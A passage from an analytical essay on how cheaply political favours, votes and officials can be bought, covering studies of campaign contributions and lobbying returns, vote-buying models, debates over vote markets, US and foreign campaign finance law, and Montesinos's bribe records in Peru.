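The best-known cheap favour is the American sugar programme, which restricts imports and subsidises domestic producers. In 1985 it survived a House vote by 267 to 146. Thomas Stratmann estimated in 1991 that a $3,000 contribution from the industry's PACs bought a legislator's vote "with almost certainty", and that without contributions the programme would have lost by 203 to 210. At $3,000 each, the 64 extra votes would have cost $192,000. The programme was worth about $1.1 billion a year to sugar producers and processors around 1990, so Ansolabehere and colleagues put the industry's gain at more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for each dollar spent on those votes.

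The same estimates imply that the industry needed to switch only four votes, at a cost of $12,000, to turn a 203–210 defeat into a victory. If that were the real price, the confectionery companies that had to buy expensive sugar could have defeated the programme for a similar sum.

More likely, the estimate credits money with votes that legislators would have cast anyway. Some donations also arrive after a vote, as a reward. Stratmann tried to correct for such problems, but the conflicting roll-call studies show how hard that is. The House was only one of several places where the programme could have been ended or revived. Nobody would have written about the $192,000 if the vote had gone the other way.

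Later figures for sugar give a lower return. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) reports that the industry's PACs gave $2.8 million in the two years to 1998, when the programme was worth over $1 billion a year to the industry. That is about $700 for each dollar donated, before counting any lobbying. It is still a remarkable return if the donations kept the programme in place. But the programme cost each American consumer only about $4 a year, and few people would organise against so small a loss.

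### Giving as consumption

Ansolabehere and colleagues think that most political giving is like giving to charity, in that people do it because they believe in the cause, enjoy taking part, or have a friend who asked, and not to buy anything. Economists call this consumption, as opposed to investment. Of the nearly $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, about $2.4 billion came from individuals. Some 21 million people gave, and the average gift was $115, which is too little to buy a subsidy.

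If donors were investing, they should give more when the government has more to hand out. In races for governor from 1976 to 2000, a 1% rise in a state's income per person was associated with about 1.2% more campaign spending, but state government spending made no detectable difference after accounting for income. Spending on presidential campaigns stayed at roughly the same share of national income from 1912 to 2000, while the federal government grew enormously. Even executives with a great deal at stake gave little. A sample of 94 top executives at 12 large companies gave about 0.05% of their pay to politics, close to the national average. Legal limits were not holding donors back, since only 4% of PAC contributions were at or near the maximum, and 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC at all.

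This is a better explanation of why people give than of why companies give so little. If $200,000 could reliably buy a $1 billion subsidy, a company would want to buy it whatever other donors' motives were. Ansolabehere and colleagues reply that politicians don't need to sell favours because they can raise money from small donors. In safe House seats, candidates raised 48% of their money from individuals and 46% from PACs. In the closest races, where they needed the most money, the shares were 60% and 31%. A candidate who can raise another $100,000 from his supporters has little reason to offer a company much for the same amount.

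Their evidence predates super PACs. Elon Musk gave $445 million in the 2026 cycle, as much as almost four million donors would have given at the average for 2000, so small donors probably protect politicians from large ones less than they used to. Musk's donations may also have been consumption, since a person with hundreds of billions of dollars can spend a great deal on politics without expecting a profit.

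### Why sellers might charge so little

A buyer doesn't have to pay what a favour is worth to him. He only has to pay enough to make the seller willing. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman worked this out for tariffs in *Protection for Sale* (1994). In their model, politicians choose the policy that maximises C + aW, where C is contributions, W is the welfare of the whole public, and a is the weight they put on a dollar of welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. A lone lobby then pays

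C = a(W₀ − W₁)

where W₀ is welfare without the favour and W₁ is welfare with it. The payment exactly compensates the politician for the cost of granting the favour, and the lobby keeps the rest of its gain.

The public includes the lobby's own members, so a transfer from consumers to an industry lowers W only by the amount it wastes. Suppose a tariff transfers $1 billion to an industry and wastes another $50 million. If a is 0.1, the lobby pays $5 million and receives 200 times as much. If other organised groups stand to lose from the tariff, they will make their own offers, and the lobby will also have to compensate the politician for turning those down, which can cost far more.

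The formula fits real data badly. Chamon and Kaplan cite a 1999 study in which Goldberg and Maggi applied the model to American trade barriers and estimated that politicians would give up $98 in contributions to avoid a $1 loss of welfare. At that rate, the tariff in the example would cost $4.9 billion, and nobody would buy it. The sugar industry's $2.8 million would pay for less than $30,000 of welfare loss, surely much less than the programme causes. Politicians must have other reasons for protecting industries, such as jobs in their districts. Even if this estimate is wrong, a low price shows that the politician gives up little by granting the favour, which may be because he wanted to grant it anyway.

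Competition between politicians could also keep prices down. Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *The Tullock paradox* that more than one coalition of legislators can usually pass a given measure, so if one charges too much, the buyer can go to a cheaper one. Competition should lower prices less when one person controls the outcome, and committee chairs and party leaders do raise substantially more than other members. But low prices alone can't explain why total spending is so small, because they should attract more buyers.

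Publicity discourages companies from spending heavily on favours, because the risk from a scandal rises steeply with the amount. Raymond La Raja argues in Cato Unbound's *How Political Institutions Constrain the Power of Corporate Money in Politics* that the press punishes companies whose donations look excessive, which is why most had stayed away from super PACs. A company that gives $10,000 attracts no attention, but one that gives $10 million for the same favour may create a scandal in which the politician loses his seat and the company loses customers. La Raja adds that strong parties leave individual members less freedom to make deals.

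The commitment problem lowers what a buyer will pay for a favour, since no court will make the politician deliver it. If politicians keep such promises half the time, a promised favour is worth half as much as a guaranteed one. For this problem alone to explain why favours are worth 1,000 times what is spent on politics, politicians would have to keep only one promise in a thousand, which is hard to believe when donors and legislators deal with each other for years.

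Companies in the same industry also free-ride, each relying on the others to pay for lobbying. Suppose 100 equal firms would share a favour, and one more dollar of lobbying would raise the industry's expected gain by $50. The firm that spends the dollar gets back only 50 cents, so no firm spends it. Trade associations exist partly to solve this problem, but they can't solve it completely if members can leave and still benefit. Free-riding doesn't explain why a single firm would underspend on a favour that only it will receive.

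None of these causes alone explains a ratio of 1,000, but their effects multiply. An industry might have 20 equal firms, spend ten times as much on lobbying as on donations, and expect politicians to keep half their promises. Free-riding would then account for a factor of 20, the uncounted lobbying for a factor of 11 and broken promises for a factor of 2. Together they could make a favour look 440 times as valuable as the donations, even though no firm was passing up a profitable chance to spend more.

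### Money held in reserve

Donations also understate influence if legislators respond to money that could be spent but hasn't been, as when they fear super PACs. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, an interest group promises each candidate that it will donate to them if they support the group and to their opponent if they don't.

In their example, the group gives $2,000 to the stronger of two candidates and threatens to give $10,000 to her opponent if she refuses to help. Refusing would cost her $2,000 and hand her opponent $10,000, so she gives as much support as an ordinary $12,000 donation would buy. The weaker candidate receives nothing, but if he refuses to help, the group can raise its gift to his rival from $2,000 to $10,000. He therefore gives as much support as he would for $8,000. In total, the group gets $20,000 worth of support for $2,000. Like a super PAC, it can use the same unspent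 money to threaten candidates in many districts.

Chamon and Kaplan calculate that their model could explain returns as large as the sugar industry's. They also tested it on House elections from 1984 to 1990. PACs without a strong party preference often gave to both parties, but very rarely to both candidates in the same race, and they gave mainly to candidates who won easily. Their model predicts this pattern, while standard models predict gifts to both sides.

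The test is not decisive, because a group that only wants access would also avoid likely losers. The theory is also hard to disprove, because it explains the missing money by threats nobody can observe. A better test would check another of the model's predictions, that a stricter cap on donations can make groups give more. The cap weakens the threat, so groups have to rely more on actual gifts, even though their influence falls. A group that only wants access would not have this reason to give more.

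### Buying a committee for three cents

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) described a way to buy a committee's decision for almost nothing. Three neighbours jointly own a green space, and a developer offers to buy it for a very low price and cover it with houses. The sale would cost each neighbour D, say $100,000, and needs two of their three votes. The developer promises each neighbour one cent for voting yes, plus D if that vote turns out to be decisive. The table shows what one neighbour gains or loses.

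| How the other two vote | He votes no | He votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | +1 cent |
| One yes, one no | 0 | −D + D + 1 cent = +1 cent |
| Both yes | −D | −D + 1 cent |

Voting yes leaves him a cent better off in every row, so all three neighbours vote yes. The sale passes three to none, so no single vote was decisive and the developer owes three cents. The neighbours have lost $300,000. Agreeing beforehand to vote no would not help them, because each would still gain a cent by breaking the agreement. The scheme works on a committee of any size under any majority rule short of unanimity.

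The price depends on several assumptions, and Dal Bó shows how it changes when they don't hold. The amounts below come from applying his results to a loss of $100,000 per neighbour.

| Change | Lowest cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| She cannot pay extra for a decisive vote | about $200,000 |
| Voting yes costs each neighbour $20,000, whatever the result | about $60,000 |
| The sale needs all three votes | about $300,000 |
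| Neighbours can bind themselves to fine anyone who votes yes | as much as they choose to make it |

In the first case she has to compensate two neighbours in full. The second resembles a legislature, where voters at home can punish a member for his own vote even if the bill would have passed without him. Dal Bó uses the last case to explain one use of political parties, which is that a party that can discipline its members makes them more expensive to buy. A rival buyer would also end free capture, although free capture could survive if entering the contest cost the rival even a little.

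The neighbours must also believe that the developer would pay. If exactly two of them voted yes, she would owe $200,000, so she needs that much money even though she expects to spend three cents. In a House of 435 members who would each lose $1 million if a bill passed, the buyer would owe $218 million if it passed by one vote. Dal Bó assumes that buyers keep their promises, perhaps to protect a reputation, but a legislator might well doubt a promise that large.

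*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) reaches a similar result with simpler offers. The buyer publicly offers small bribes to a large majority, and each member accepts because he expects the proposal to pass anyway. Larger committees and open voting make this cheaper, while stricter majority rules and more varied members make it more expensive. In a real legislature, publicly offering bribes to most of the members would mean openly admitting a crime. It is easier to imagine a legal version in which members go along with a bill they dislike because it will pass anyway and opposing it would lose them a donor.

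### Average and marginal returns

The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 temporarily let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of at most 5.25%, instead of up to 35%. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, found that firms lobbying for this tax holiday gained over $220 for every dollar they spent. The blog post *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009) puts the totals at $283 million in costs and $62 billion in benefits. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009) reports that the drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion.

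The $220 is an average return, the total gain divided by the total spending. It doesn't measure the marginal return, which is what one more dollar would have earned. It is also calculated as if each firm's savings came from its own lobbying, although the law offered the same rate to companies that had not lobbied. By this method, a company that spent $1 on lobbying and saved $1 billion would have a return of $1 billion per dollar, even if its lobbying had no effect on the law.

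In *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014) tried to estimate the marginal return on lobbying. To separate the effect of lobbying from that of having more profit abroad, they used the ideology of the member of Congress to whom each firm had historically given most, reasoning that a firm with a conservative ally needs to lobby less for a tax cut. For the median firm, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings, which they treat as an upper bound because it ignores lobbying in earlier years. Even this estimate is hard to interpret because extra lobbying could not get one firm a better rate than its competitors, so the result may partly reflect that firms with more money abroad had more reason to lobby.

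The return of $220 per lobbying dollar also comes from a single example, the 2004 tax holiday, which researchers could study because it passed. Congress had about $50 billion to redistribute that year because a trade ruling had forced it to repeal an export subsidy. Stephen Mazza, one of the three researchers who calculated the return, said that nobody knows whether it is normal. The calculation also leaves out what companies spent lobbying for a second holiday, which they were still seeking ten years later. If one campaign in 20 succeeds and the others cost the same and gain nothing, the average return falls from $220 per dollar to $11.

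*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) covers failed proposals as well as successful ones. Its data include 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law. Kang estimated that lobbying by all sides changed a policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points on average. Yet the average return was between 137% and 152%, or roughly $2.40 to $2.50 back for each dollar spent, because the policies are so valuable. The coal industry's lobbying coalition spent about $292,000 per policy, and the average policy was worth $802 million to it. To earn its estimated return, the coalition needed to change the chance of enactment by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

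The same estimates show how quickly the marginal return can fall. The table uses Kang's figures for a policy that only one lobby supports and that would otherwise have no chance of passing. The policy is assumed to be worth $800 million to the lobby.

| Total spending | Chance of enactment | Average gain per dollar | Gain per dollar since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005% | $40 | $40 |
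| $66,000 | 0.017% | $2.06 | $1.48 |
| $3 million | 0.050% | $0.13 | $0.09 |

A lobbyist who spent $66,000 could truthfully tell his client that the lobbying had returned twice what it cost, but if the client then raised the budget to $3 million, it would lose most of that money.

Kang could not observe what each coalition spent on each policy, or what most policies were worth. She inferred both by assuming that every lobby spends until one more dollar brings in exactly one more dollar. She therefore assumed the break-even marginal return rather than discovering it. She also warns that lobbying may influence which proposals reach Congress, an effect her estimates would miss.

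Kang's main estimates suggest that money is far better at stopping policies than at passing them. Spending $3 million against a policy that was otherwise certain to pass could cut its chance by 1.2 percentage points, about 24 times the effect shown in the table. The gap disappeared when she used a different formula for how spending affects enactment. But a study of the 2009 climate bill also found that lobbying by firms that expected to lose from the bill was significantly more effective, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

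Stephen Ansolabehere argued in Cato Unbound's *Empirical Assumptions about Rents* that political rents exist but offer returns similar to those on other investments. Kang's average return of $2.40 per dollar looks too high for that, and she suggests that something, such as limited access to officials, keeps more buyers from entering. But $2.40 is much less puzzling than $220, and a company deciding whether to spend more should care about the marginal return rather than the average.

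### Why the low price would not last

If the sugar industry's supposed return of $26,000 per dollar held at any scale, about $270 million would buy control of the annual federal budget. Musk spent far more than that in 2026, and his party lost both chambers of Congress. Cheap favours are mostly obscure and unopposed. A buyer who wants more has to ask for things that other people will pay to prevent, as California's billionaires did with Proposition 40. His costs then look more like those of the $500 million contest than the $192,000 donation.

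Politicians also have more to lose when the favour is larger. A legislator who votes for a sugar subsidy keeps his seat and can do another favour next year, but one who helps a donor take lasting control of the government gives up his own power, every future donation and possibly his freedom. In Grossman and Helpman's model, the donor has to compensate him for these losses, so the price of a subsidy is a very poor guide to the price of controlling a government, if such control can be bought at all.

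## Which sales of political power are forbidden, and why?

Most countries forbid the simplest ways of buying power, such as paying citizens for their votes or officials for their decisions. They usually still let a rich person pay for advertising to sway voters or help fund a legislator's campaign. These substitutes generally cost more or buy less power, which is one reason converting money into power is inefficient.

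### Blocked exchanges

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer used the term "blocked exchange" for a sale that a society refuses to allow. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argued that each good has its own rules of distribution, which depend on what people think the good is for. Offices should go to qualified people, for example, and votes to every citizen. Walzer accepted that a rich person could own a bigger house than a poor one, but he objected to dominance, where people can use one good, such as money, to get all the others.

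Walzer's list of blocked exchanges, which the blogger merjet46 (2019) summarises in *Spheres of Justice #6*, includes several forms of power as well as human beings and the Pulitzer Prize. Citizens may not sell their votes, and officials may not sell their decisions. Nobody may buy a political office, a verdict in a criminal trial, or an exemption from military service or jury duty. In an interview in *The Free Market and Morality*, Walzer said that money would be harmless if it bought only things like rare books and fancy dinners.

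One of his examples is the American draft of 1863. A man drafted for the Civil War could hire a substitute or pay the government $300, roughly a year's wages for a labourer. Many people were furious that the rich could buy their way out, and over 100 died in riots in New York that July. The next year Congress ended the $300 payment for most men but still let them hire substitutes.

The economist James Tobin had drawn a similar line before Walzer. He accepted markets for most things but, as Dimand (2003) recounts in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, he wanted to combine cash payments to the poor with equal shares of essential goods, distributed outside the market. He also supported the ban on selling votes, though he conceded that any good graduate student could prove that such sales benefit both buyer and seller. He thought a vote market would concentrate power in the rich, especially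 those who owed their wealth to government privilege. A sugar producer, for instance, could use the profits from a subsidy to buy the votes needed to renew it.

Arthur Okun argued that a democracy gives out rights equally and free of charge, and must stop people from trading them to keep them equal. As he wrote in *Equality and Efficiency* (1975), "the market needs to be kept in its place". He also saw that people can use money to get around this restriction. His two main examples, according to Reed College's *Economics 201*, were rich defendants who hire better lawyers and donors who pay for campaigns and lobbying, and neither involves selling a right.

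Walzer's list mixes two kinds of limit, which the philosopher Judith Andre separated in *Blocked Exchanges: A Taxonomy* (1992). Some things cannot be sold because the sale destroys what the buyer wanted. For example, a paid companion is not a friend, and a prize that anyone can buy does not honour the winner. Other sales are possible but forbidden. Sandel (2013) gives the example of kidneys, which people buy on the black market, so the question is whether the law should allow these sales.

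A bought vote or verdict has the same effect as an honest one, so only law, custom and conscience restrain buyers. Money can't secure sincere support in the same way. A billionaire can pay a crowd to attend his rally, but it may not come once he stops paying.

### The argument over vote markets

Until recently, almost no philosopher defended the open sale of votes. In *Vote Markets* (2014), Christopher Freiman gave four reasons for legalizing it. First, both sides gain from a sale, or they would not agree to it. Second, the state already gives citizens wide discretion over their votes, since it lets them vote selfishly or for openly racist candidates. Third, legislators already trade votes with one another, and candidates promise subsidies to groups whose support they want. Fourth, a market would give more influence to people who care more about an election. If 50.01% of voters barely prefer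 one candidate and the remaining 49.99% would emigrate if that candidate won, Freiman thinks the other candidate should probably win.

The first argument leaves out everyone outside the sale. Freiman discusses an example from the economist Greg Mankiw, in which three voters decide on a $9 project funded by a $3 tax on each of them. The project is worth $8 to Andy and nothing to Ben or Carl, so it should fail. But Andy can buy Ben's vote for $4. The table shows the result.

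| Voter | Value of the project | Tax | Payment for the vote | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy | $8 | −$3 | −$4 | +$1 |
| Ben | $0 | −$3 | +$4 | +$1 |
| Carl | $0 | −$3 | $0 | −$3 |

Andy and Ben each gain a dollar, and the group as a whole loses one. Freiman replies, following Sandel, that Carl would have lost just as much if Andy had persuaded Ben to vote yes, and nobody wants to ban persuasion. The reply shows that harm to a third person isn't enough to justify a ban, but it doesn't restore the claim that vote sales make people better off overall.

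A bigger problem with the argument from strength of feeling is that bids also depend on wealth. Suppose two people care equally about an election and each spends 0.01% of their wealth on votes. The one with $100 million spends $10,000, while the one with $10,000 spends $1, so the richer person can buy 10,000 times as many votes.

The philosopher Debra Satz first argues against vote markets, in *Noxious Markets*, a chapter of *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), on the grounds that the poor would be much more likely to sell than the rich, giving the rich disproportionate power over them. Freiman answers that the rich already have disproportionate power in democracies without vote markets. He argues that any rules that would reduce this power, such as redistributing income or capping campaign spending, should work equally well on vote purchases. He thinks a cap on purchases might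 even be easier to enforce, because the state could refuse to count votes from a buyer who had exceeded it.

*Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth* (Archer, Engelen and Ivanković, 2017) tests whether such rules could work. It examines a scheme by the philosopher James Stacey Taylor for an imaginary society of 30 poor, 60 middle-class and 10 rich people. A vote costs $1 from a poor seller, $50 from a middle-class seller and $10,000 from a rich seller, and a buyer has to buy from all three classes in proportion to their numbers. The smallest package is three poor votes, six middle-class votes and one rich vote. It costs $10,303, which is more than everything a poor person owns. A rich person could buy all 100 votes for $103,030, about 0.1% of their fortune.

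Stricter rules could prevent this, such as letting only political parties buy votes and giving them small, equal budgets. But Archer and colleagues point out that the parties would then mostly pay for votes they would have won anyway, and citizens who felt strongly could no longer buy any. So a vote market either lets the rich dominate or loses most of the benefits that Freiman claimed for it. This argument doesn't rule out every design, but defenders of vote markets have to produce one that works.

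Satz's second argument would apply even if everyone had the same income. She holds that voting is a joint decision about the common good, and that when people sell their votes, representatives can no longer learn from the result what the public thinks is best. Satz (2023), in *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets*, adds that a seller is trading something he does not fully own. Freiman replies that this may be a good moral rule but would make a bad law, because the same reasoning would justify prosecuting a farmer who votes for his own subsidy, or disregarding the votes of people who know nothing about the candidates.

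Freiman is right that the law can't check voters' motives, but paying a farmer for his vote differs from promising him a subsidy. If the candidate wins, the farmer gets the subsidy whichever way he voted, so the promise leaves him free to vote against it. A vote buyer pays only if the farmer votes as agreed. The law can ban payments made on that condition without anyone having to check voters' motives.

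Freiman also argues that votes would sell for too little to make the offer irresistible to the poor. In an election in Dodge County, Georgia, two candidates for county commissioner illegally bought votes at $20 to $40 each. The winner's margin was 31 votes out of about 11,000. But even if a low price protects sellers, it is a reason to worry about who could buy. At $40 each, the loser could have won by spending $1,280 on 32 more votes from people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

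Sides and colleagues estimate that winning a vote through television advertising in a presidential election costs about $365. If votes could be bought legally at the Georgia price, the roughly 230,000 votes that separated the candidates in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin in 2024 would have cost about $9 million, less than a twentieth of what Musk's super PAC spent. Rival buyers would push the price up, perhaps by a lot, but the comparison suggests that the ban on vote buying makes elections considerably more expensive to buy.

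### When offices and army commissions were for sale

Governments have openly sold some of the things on Walzer's list. The French crown sold public offices from the sixteenth century, and from 1604 an official could sell his office or leave it to his heirs if he paid an annual fee of a sixtieth of its value. By the eighteenth century there were about 70,000 such offices, according to the historian William Doyle. They included seats in the *parlements*, the high courts that registered royal laws. The philosopher Montesquieu inherited one of these seats, sold it, and later defended the sale of offices in *The Spirit of the Laws*.

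Buying an office in France before the Revolution was much safer than buying a politician's promise is today, because the buyer had legal title to the office and the king could not properly dismiss him without repaying him. This security made some judges bold enough to obstruct royal laws. But the power a fortune could buy this way was limited, because an office came with fixed duties and its owner could not use it to command the army or choose the king's ministers. The revolutionaries abolished the sale of offices in August 1789.

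In Britain, most infantry and cavalry officers bought their commissions until 1871. The official price for the rank of lieutenant-colonel in an ordinary infantry regiment was £4,500, and buyers often paid more. The army did not sell the rank of general, or commissions in the artillery and engineers, where officers needed technical training. Defenders said that officers from propertied families would be unlikely to turn the army against the established order. When the House of Lords held up a bill to end the sales, Gladstone's government had Queen Victoria cancel the royal warrant that allowed them, and Parliament compensated the officers.

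A rich man could buy a commission to command several hundred soldiers, but they obeyed him as an officer of the Crown. The purchase did not entitle him to order them to march on Parliament. The sale of commissions is therefore poor evidence that money can buy an army for the buyer's own use, which is a separate question covered by laws on mercenaries.

Military service has also moved towards the market. The United States ended the draft in 1973, partly because the economist Milton Friedman persuaded President Nixon that it was like indentured servitude. Satz observes that service, once a duty of citizenship, became a private choice that depends partly on pay, and that by 2009 the United States had more private contractors than troops in Afghanistan. Taxpayers now pay volunteers to serve, so nobody has to buy an exemption.

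These changes are a problem for Walzer because, if the right rule for distributing an office depends on what a society takes the office to be, he has little ground for criticising a society that takes it to be property. Satz rejects that approach and asks whether a sale undermines people's standing as equal citizens. Her test settles the question of votes in a democracy more firmly, but it is less useful for judging societies that never treated their members as equals.

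It is now a federal crime in the United States to pay someone for help in getting an appointed federal office. However, presidents of both parties have often made large donors ambassadors, even though a 1980 law says campaign contributions should not be a factor. Any agreement to exchange a donation for the post would be a crime, so donors have to give first, without a promise that they will be appointed.

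### Votes and petition signatures

American federal law bans paying people to vote or to register in any election with a federal candidate on the ballot, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The ban covers both the person who offers the money and the person who takes it, and it applies even if the buyer doesn't care how the person votes. Campaigns may still advertise, pay canvassers to visit voters, and drive people to the polls.

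Musk tested the limits of this law in October 2024. His super PAC, America PAC, offered $47 to anyone who got a registered voter in a swing state to sign its petition supporting free speech and the right to bear arms. It later offered $100 to each registered voter in Pennsylvania who signed, and then began giving $1 million to a signer each day.

The election law scholar Richard Hasen called the giveaway clearly illegal. Only registered voters could win, so the prize could be a payment for registering. Musk's defenders replied that he was paying for signatures, and that people who had registered years before could sign too. The Justice Department warned America PAC that the giveaway might break the law, but brought no charges before the election.

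Philadelphia's district attorney sued under state laws on lotteries and consumer protection instead. At a hearing the day before the election, Musk's side said that America PAC had not chosen the winners at random after all, but had picked them as paid spokespeople. The judge let the giveaway continue. In 2025 a federal judge in Texas allowed a signer to proceed with a suit claiming that Musk had misled people about their chance of winning. Neither case settled whether the payments broke the ban on vote buying.

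Even if paying for signatures is legal, it is a weak substitute for buying votes. America PAC could check that people had registered and signed, but not how they voted, because the ballot is secret. Most signers probably supported Trump already. If one in 20 would otherwise have stayed at home, paying each signer $100 would cost $2,000 per extra vote, more than five times the cost of gaining a vote through television. The petition also gave the campaign names and contact details, which may have been worth more to it than the signatures.

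### Officials' decisions

Bribery law forbids paying an official for a decision, and the Supreme Court has interpreted that law narrowly. Bob McDonnell, then governor of Virginia, and his wife accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his company's dietary supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings for him and hosted an event for the product. A jury convicted McDonnell of corruption, but in 2016 the Court unanimously overturned the conviction, holding that setting up a meeting or hosting an event is not by itself an "official act". Prosecutors must show that the official made a decision, or agreed to make one or to press another official to make one.

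Under this ruling, federal bribery law forbids paying officials for decisions but not for access. A businessman may not pay a governor to order the study, but the law does not stop him from paying for an introduction to the people who could order it. Other laws on gifts to officials may still apply, and in many states they are stricter.

In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that the main federal law against bribing state and local officials does not cover gratuities, meaning rewards given after an official act without a prior agreement. James Snyder, the mayor of Portage, Indiana, had received $13,000 from a truck company after the city bought about $1.1 million worth of rubbish trucks from it. He said the money was for consulting. State and local laws may still ban gratuities, and a different federal law bans them for federal officials.

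Even where gratuities are legal, a company can't legally commit to paying one. If it agrees on a reward with a mayor before he awards it a contract, the reward is a bribe. Without an agreement, the mayor has to award the contract without knowing whether he will be paid. But a company that always rewards officials who help it may not need to promise anything. After a few such payments, every mayor in the area could expect one, and prosecutors would have no agreement to prove.

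The law protects campaign contributions even more. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a contribution counts as extortion by an official only if he takes it in return for an explicit promise to do or not do something official. A donor may tell a senator what he wants and give him money the same week, as long as neither makes one a condition of the other, but neither can enforce any understanding they reach this way.

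### Contributions and spending

The modern American rules come from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). After Watergate, Congress had limited both what people could give to candidates and what anyone could spend on a federal campaign. The Supreme Court upheld the limits on giving because large gifts could corrupt politicians or appear to. It struck down the limits on spending as restrictions on speech. It also rejected the idea that the government may limit some people's speech to give others a more equal voice. That idea is close to the reason Walzer, Tobin and Satz would give for limiting spending.

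In the 2026 cycle, an individual could give a federal candidate at most $3,500 for each election, counting the primary and the general election separately. The limit stops a billionaire from becoming a candidate's main source of money. He can still spend without limit on his own candidacy, as Bloomberg did, or on independent expenditures. Since *Citizens United*, companies and unions have been able to make independent expenditures too. A lower court ruled in 2010 that groups making only such expenditures could accept gifts of any size, which created super PACs.

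On 30 June 2026, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC*, the Supreme Court removed another limit, the cap on how much parties could spend in coordination with their candidates. In 2025 the cap for a Senate candidate ranged from about $127,000 to $3.9 million, depending on the state's population. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that such caps violate the First Amendment, overruling its 2001 decision. The dissent warned of "untold harm" to the political system, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026).

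The majority reasoned that preventing corruption or its appearance is the government's only legitimate interest in restricting campaign money. FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that this means quid pro quo corruption, in which someone contributes in exchange for an official act. The 2001 decision had also allowed limits meant to curb "undue influence" on officeholders, but the Court no longer accepts that reason. The majority also thought other rules were enough to stop donors from using a party to get around the limit on gifts to candidates. If a donor tells the party to pass a gift on to a particular candidate, the gift counts towards that limit, and parties have to disclose what they receive and spend.

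A donor may not need to give any instructions. Suppose a senator in a close race asks a billionaire to give to the party, and the party then spends heavily on the race because it is close. The senator knows who gave, and the party can now plan its advertising with him. The ruling left in place the limits on what individuals may give to parties, according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*. The basic limit for a national party committee was $44,300 a year in the 2026 cycle. A donor can give far more in total through a joint fundraising committee, which divides one large cheque among a candidate and several party committees. In 2024 the joint committees of both presidential candidates accepted more than $800,000 from one person.

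The ruling therefore probably helps parties more than it helps any one billionaire. Covington, in *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), expects it to shift the balance of campaign spending towards the national parties. But $800,000 is very little compared with the more than $290 million Musk spent on the 2024 election. Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, expect super PACs and other outside groups to remain popular, and they are still the obvious choice for anyone who wants to spend tens of millions.

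Foreigners face a much stricter rule. Foreign governments, foreign companies, and people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents of the United States may not contribute to or spend money on candidates in federal, state or local elections. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the country may exclude foreigners from choosing its government. But foreigners may pay for lobbying, usually after registering, and may fund issue advertisements that do not call for a candidate's election or defeat. The American subsidiary of a foreign company may make independent expenditures if it uses money earned in the United States and American citizens or permanent residents decide how to spend it.

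### Spending caps in other countries

Many countries limit campaign spending itself, which the United States can't do under *Buckley*. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, keeps a database of such rules for about 180 countries. In its 2012 overview, a little over 40% of countries limited what candidates could spend, and about 30% limited what parties could. In Weschle's later survey of freer countries, a higher share limited candidates' spending.

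How strict a spending cap is depends on which spenders and which kinds of spending it covers. The table compares five countries at a recent national election.

| Election | Limit on one person's gift | Limit on spending | Main legal outlet for a very rich donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2026 | $3,500 per candidate per election | None | Independent expenditures |
| France, 2022 (president) | €4,600 | About €22.5 million for a candidate who reaches the second round | Owning news media |
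| Britain, 2024 | None for eligible donors | About £34 million for a party contesting every seat in Great Britain | Gifts to a party |
| India, 2024 | None | Up to 9.5 million rupees per candidate, none for parties | Gifts to a party |
| Germany, 2025 | None | None | Gifts to a party, which has to report large ones |

Britain and the United States have nearly opposite rules on campaign money. A British billionaire could give a party £10 million, but the party could not use it to exceed its spending cap in the year before the election. An American billionaire can give a candidate very little but can spend as much as he likes independently of the campaign. The British rule limits how far one side can outspend the other, but it does less to stop a party from depending on one donor. India's cap on candidates' spending restrains them less than it appears to, because a party can spend without limit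 on its general campaign.

France limits both political donations and campaign spending. President Nicolas Sarkozy spent almost twice the legal maximum on his 2012 re-election campaign, and his team hid the excess with false invoices. In 2013 the Constitutional Council, which had found only a small part of the overspending, refused him about €11 million in public reimbursement, and his party's supporters covered the loss with donations. A court convicted him of illegal campaign financing in 2021, nine years after he lost the election. If he had won, he would have been immune from prosecution until he left office.

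## What happens where votes and officials are bought anyway?

People who illegally buy votes, judges and legislators rarely leave records of what they paid, but Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief in the 1990s, demanded receipts for his bribes and filmed many of the people who took them. His records show what he paid for different parts of the state and help explain why some cost much more than others.

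### A price list from Peru

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990 without an established party behind him, and put Montesinos in charge of the national intelligence service. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) worked out what Montesinos paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main goal was to win Fujimori a third term. They drew on receipts, transcripts of his tapes, congressional inquiries, journalists' work and their own interviews.

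| Sellers | Usual payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 |
| The three biggest private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million each | over $3 million for all channels |

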